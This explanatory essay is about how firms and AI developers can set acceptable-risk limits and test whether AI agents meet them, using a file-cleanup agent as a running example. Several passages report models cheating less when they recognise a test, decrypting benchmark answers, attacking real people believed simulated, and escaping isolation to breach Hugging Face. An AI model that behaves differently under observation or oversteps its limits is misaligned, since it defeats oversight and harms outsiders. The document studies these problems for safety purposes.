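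Telling a model that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its score. But telling it the evaluation's purpose moved the score substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose. For instance, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning in order to finish the job.

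A small experiment on a newer model had a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. Because the line also hints at what the test measures, this result may be compatible with OpenAI's. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring. Although peralice describes the work as very tentative, it suggests that a model can do well on obvious tests of honesty without being equally honest elsewhere.

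Developers don't always report how large this effect is. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behaviour. To enforce a limit, a company needs to know at least the direction of the effect, because if recognising a test makes the agent more careful, the real hazard rate is higher than the measured one.

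For a very cautious bound, the company could count only the runs in which the model gave no sign of considering that it was in a test. If that were 4% of runs, as with Mythos 5.2, only 12 runs in a clean test of 300 would count, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 22%. This is probably too pessimistic, because recognising a test often doesn't change the model's behaviour. It could also be too optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

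Harmful acts in a test should count in full even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A storage agent that deletes a contract because it believes the folder is part of a test could make the same mistake in real use.

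### Keeping the tests fresh and realistic

Models can also recognise a particular test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a public web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. The storage company should keep its scenarios private and replace them regularly, especially after using them to improve the agent. Otherwise, good results may show only that the agent can handle the folders in those scenarios.

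Incidents are a good source of new scenarios. OpenAI built tests from the failures it had seen in a model that worked on long tasks, and found that improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely in real use.

Another way to make tests realistic is to reuse real work. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking recent conversations, removing identifying details, replaying the openings and letting a new model continue from there. The method is meant to cover more situations, match real use more closely and give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. The storage company could restore copies of its folders as they were on past nights and let a new agent clean them up. By now the company would know which of the deleted files someone later needed.

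Outside testers usually can't do this for a commercial model. As OpenAI acknowledges, real conversations are private, so often only the company that built the model can see the most informative evidence.

Even a realistic test undercounts harm if some of it goes undetected. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the program that detects cheating may miss some cases. Testers can correct for this by planting known cases, measuring the share d that the detector finds, and dividing the upper bound by d.

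Suppose the company restores 60 past nights and runs the agent ten times on each. The limit is one wrongly trashed contract in 36.5 nights, or about 2.7% of nights. The testers find a wrongly trashed contract in 2 of the 600 runs (0.33%), each on a different night. If all the runs are independent, the upper bound is about 1%, or 1.3% if the testers find only 80% of wrongly trashed contracts. The agent seems to meet the limit easily.

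But the ten runs on each night share the same files. If the company cautiously counts each night as one trial, which fails if any run goes wrong, it has two failures in 60 trials. The upper bound is about 10% before any correction for missed cases, so the test can't support the limit. Running each night another hundred times wouldn't help. The company would need about 290 different nights, with no more than two failures among them. Until then, it could keep the agent out of the folders that hold contracts.

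## Deciding who sets the exchange rate and when it changes

Tests can show whether an agent meets a limit, but someone has to choose the limit and decide how many cleared folders a saved contract is worth. For most agents, several parties make these choices one after another, usually without writing down a number.

### Five parties and the costs they don't bear

| Who | How they set the rate | What they know best | Costs they mostly don't bear |
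|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and default settings | How the agent behaves across many customers | Customers' lost work, harm to customers and outsiders |
| Deploying firm | Permissions | What its files are worth and whether anyone can restore them | Harm to outsiders |
| User | Settings and approvals | What the task is worth | Harm to colleagues and outsiders |
| Benchmark author | Scoring weights | How agents compare on the same tasks | All of them |
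| Regulator | Law | What companies report about serious incidents | Lost work |

Lawsuits, contracts and damaged reputations shift some of the harm back to whoever caused it, but rarely all of it. Suppose an employee can save ten minutes, worth $5, by letting the agent skip a check. Skipping it creates a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs the employee's own team $100 and a customer $20,000. The team's expected loss is 10 cents, so the employee skips the check. The expected loss to the team and the customer together is $20.10, about four times what the employee saved.

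Developers can harm outsiders even before they sell anything. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes cybersecurity tests in which the company ran models with reduced safeguards to see everything they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in caused by tests whose results went to OpenAI.

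No single party in the table has both the knowledge and the right incentives. One workable arrangement lets each party tighten but not loosen what the previous party set, just as an airline may shorten a repair deadline but not extend it. People can reasonably have more freedom where only they would be harmed. Inside the storage company, the manager whose target is freed disk space shouldn't decide what a customer's record is worth.

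### What developers have promised

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage the risk of catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none expressed that limit as severity multiplied by probability.

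Several frameworks specified how bad an outcome would have to be to meet their threshold. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. Severity alone is little guide to how much risk a company accepts, because a one in 100 chance of such a disaster each year is 10,000 times the risk of a one in a million chance. No company committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as a maximum share of attacks that succeed.

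These scores rate written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score. Two of the leading companies have also published newer documents. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes the company's earlier promise to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers do. It now sets out recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The company does commit to publishing a report every three to six months explaining whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks.

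OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes estimating both the severity and the probability of some harms, and bases the decision to accept a risk on tiers of capability, safety margins and "a holistic judgment". Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a highly capable model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing a new version. None of these policies gives a maximum acceptable probability of disaster.

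### Why capabilities stand in for risk

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards, rather than a maximum risk. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

A developer can test for that ability before release. The probability of harm is much harder to estimate, because it also depends on who wants to attack, how good the defences are and how many people get access. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that for some risks, such as losing control of a model, there are no relevant historical data. They accept that capabilities serve as a proxy, but argue that the proxy mainly captures whether harm is possible and often neglects the circumstances that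 make it likely. This makes it harder for developers to justify how strong their safeguards need to be.

The storage company would have the same difficulty with a threshold such as "the agent can delete files permanently". If the agent crosses it, the company has a good reason to add a trash folder. But the company still wouldn't know how many contracts it would lose with the folder in place, so it couldn't use the threshold to decide whether a second check is worth the lost work.

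### No worse than the others

Developers can also avoid stating an acceptable risk by stating only the marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with a new system and the risk in a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

The choice of baseline matters because small increases in risk can accumulate if the baseline moves with each release. If a company may release any model that is at most 5% riskier than its last, the risk can about double after 15 releases, even though each one followed the rule. If two rivals may each release a model up to 10% riskier than the other's latest, the risk can double in eight combined releases. A rule that forbids any increase has the same weakness if the tests are too small to detect a 5% rise.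 The "equal to or better than" rule for collision warnings avoided this problem because the engineers compared every version with the same existing system.

Comparisons with rivals have a second problem, which arises even if no model gets worse. Suppose five companies sell models that would help with a certain kind of attack, and criminals carry out 100 such attacks a year. If one company withdraws its model, the criminals switch to another and the number of attacks stays at 100. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of about zero, even though the attacks might stop if all five withdrew their models.

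Anthropic considers its rivals because, if one developer pauses while others go ahead, those with the weakest protections set the pace. That is a fair description of what one company can achieve alone, and it is also why the decision can't safely be left to each company. The argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. A criminal can switch models, but whether the storage company loses a contract depends on the agent it runs, so a safer agent helps regardless of what rivals sell.

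The policy does restrict how Anthropic may use the argument. If a marginal comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company must also describe its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports cover overall as well as marginal risk, so Anthropic can use them to signal that the industry's total risk is too high. Publishing the total makes drift visible but doesn't prevent it.

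Some of Anthropic's other commitments depend on what rivals do. If it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model able to automate AI research, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety, and will delay if it has to. Neither commitment applies when some rivals are careful and others aren't, which is probably the most likely situation.

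A fixed baseline is a simpler protection against drift. OpenAI measures how much more a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world whose best AI models are those from 2023. Dangerous models released last year don't make either comparison easier to pass. The storage company could likewise compare the losses from each version of its agent with those from the final year in which employees cleared the files by hand, as well as with those from the previous version.

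### What the law requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and appropriate to the system's purpose. The Act doesn't set those thresholds or specify how much residual risk is acceptable. An agent that clears out old files probably isn't high-risk in the Act's sense, so even if the Act did set limits, they wouldn't apply to the storage company.

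Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code requires criteria for accepting risk, with a safety margin to allow for uncertain tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, hold back the model or withdraw it. But the developer may estimate a risk in words, such as "moderate", or as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros.

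California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues report that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could discourage precise commitments, since it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep successful attacks below 1% than a promise to have "appropriate" safeguards.

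The law does set numbers, but only for severity. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to comply with it, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect in January 2027. New York's law will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. None of the three state laws requires a company to state the probability of harm it will accept. Lost contracts and slide decks are far too small for these laws to cover, so developers, firms and users still set the exchange rate for ordinary work.

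### One published rate or many

British railways already use a published rate. ORR expects them to value a major injury at a tenth of a death, a reportable minor injury at 1/200 and a smaller one at 1/1,000. A measure that prevents 0.02 deaths, 0.5 major injuries and 4 reportable minor ones a year counts as preventing 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.09 deaths. At roughly £2.4 million per death, that is worth about £216,000 a year. Every railway uses the same value for the harm but works out its own cost for the measure.

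A similar table for agents could give one rate for each severity class, and every benchmark could use it. The best argument for this is that whoever sets the weights can determine which agent ranks first. Under safe completion, a harmful success scores no worse than doing nothing, and a developer can advertise whichever benchmark has weights that favor its agent. With a published rate, nobody could quietly give less weight to harm to outsiders, just as a railway can't avoid a safety measure by placing a lower value on its passengers' lives.

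The argument against a single exchange rate is that the same act, such as deleting a database, does far more damage at a firm without good backups. People also differ in how much risk they will accept for a benefit, as patients do. The rate also depends on what a completed task is worth. If a lost contract costs $20,000 and a cleared folder is worth $5, one lost contract offsets 4,000 cleared folders. For an agent that prepares tax returns worth $200 each, the same loss offsets 100 returns.

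That last difficulty disappears if the published table states harm in money terms and each firm divides by the value of its own tasks, but the others remain. A shared value makes most sense for harm to outsiders, who have no say in a firm's settings, and least sense for harm that a firm does only to itself.

Benchmark authors don't have to settle this, because they can report the results at several rates. Here are the scores of the storage company's two candidate agents over 100 test folders:

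| Completions cancelled by one harmful act | Agent A | Agent B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79 | 69.7 | A |
| 1 | 70 | 67 | A |
| 10 | −20 | 40 | B |
| 100 | −920 | −230 | No agent |

A reader who considers a harmful act about as bad as ten lost completions can use the third row. Authors should fix the range of rates before they see the results, and publish the number of harmful acts in each severity class, so that a firm with an unusual rate or fewer hazards can recalculate the scores. A single ranking would be more convenient, but it would be wrong for many of the people using it.

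### When to revisit the decision

A firm shouldn't expect its first decision to last. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that in older safety-critical industries, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) is revised from the start of development until the system is retired. They criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on release.

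It helps to decide the exchange rate separately from the safeguard. The rate should change when the value of a harm or of a completed task changes. The safeguard may need to change even if the rate stays the same, because the hazard or the amount of lost work has changed. Four events should prompt a firm to check both.

An incident is the most obvious reason to change the exchange rate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) named the Hugging Face break-in as one of two developments that underscored growing risks. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and tightened its controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. For the storage company, one lost contract in the first year doesn't prove that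 the agent exceeds a limit of one lost contract in ten years, since an agent exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of losing at least one in a year. Two in a year would be far stronger evidence, since an agent at the limit has only about a 0.5% chance of losing that many.

OpenAI's other development was a new capability. Early evidence suggested that its model Astra might reach the company's highest level of cyber capability. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had, so the model required stronger safeguards. By the end of September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A firm that only uses a model should likewise repeat its tests with each upgrade, even if the developer describes the new version as safer.

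Giving an agent wider permissions can change the exchange rate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns different safeguards to research, internal use and public release, as more people and systems come within a model's reach. Each harmful act costs the storage company $400, equivalent to 80 completions, so the company rejects the strict setting of its check, which loses 200 completions for each further harmful act it prevents. If the agent then gets access to folders where the average harmful act costs $1,100, the rate rises to 220 completions and the strict setting becomes worthwhile.

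A safeguard that sacrifices fewer completions can reverse the decision even if the exchange rate stays the same. At 80 completions per harmful act, the company would adopt a new version of the strict setting if it lost only 2,000 more completions a month than the standard one, instead of 6,000, because it would then lose about 67 completions for each further harmful act prevented. Anthropic has made a similar commitment to put significant effort into matching a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a release.

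A firm should write down in advance what will trigger a review of its numbers, or it may revise them only when they become inconvenient. OpenAI says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. The storage company could do this in a few lines, such as "review if the agent gets access to a new department".

### Relaxing a check

Removing a safeguard needs its own rule, because the people who find it annoying notice it every day, and nobody sees the accidents it prevents. ORR says that removing an existing control is usually acceptable only in one of three cases:

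- circumstances have changed, for example because another measure now controls the risk
- people understand the hazard differently
- the cost of keeping the control is clearly grossly disproportionate to the risk it reduces

A year without incidents is not one of the listed reasons to change the exchange rate, because if no contract has got past the storage company's check, the check may be working.

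A reliable trash folder could meet the first condition once drills have shown that employees restore what they need. An inspection showing that some folders hold only automatic test exports could meet the second. The third requires comparing the check's cost with the harm it prevents. The check costs $20,000 a month in lost work. If only 0.2% of folders now contain a hazard and a mistake costs $100, the check prevents $1,200 of harm a month. It then costs nearly 17 times its benefit, and the company could drop it even with a disproportion factor of 10. But if one mistake in 1,000 also costs $1 million, the benefit is $13,200 and the ratio is about 1.5, so the company would keep the check with any factor above that.

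ORR's list also doesn't include competitors operating without the control. Anthropic gave a reason close to this when it withdrew its promise about absolute risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The comparison with railways is not entirely fair, since ORR can hold all of Britain's railways to the same rule and no regulator does that for AI developers worldwide. Anthropic also withdrew a promise about future models and says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Still, if a developer relaxes a limit when rivals ignore it, the limit offers the least protection when competition is strongest.

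Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that without a log of changes and reasons, observers can't easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding. The storage company's log could record which of the three conditions applies, the evidence for it and who approved the change. For the first few months after relaxing the check, the company could keep the old setting running without letting it block deletions. It could then list the deletions the old setting would have stopped, and restore any contracts among them while they were still in the trash.
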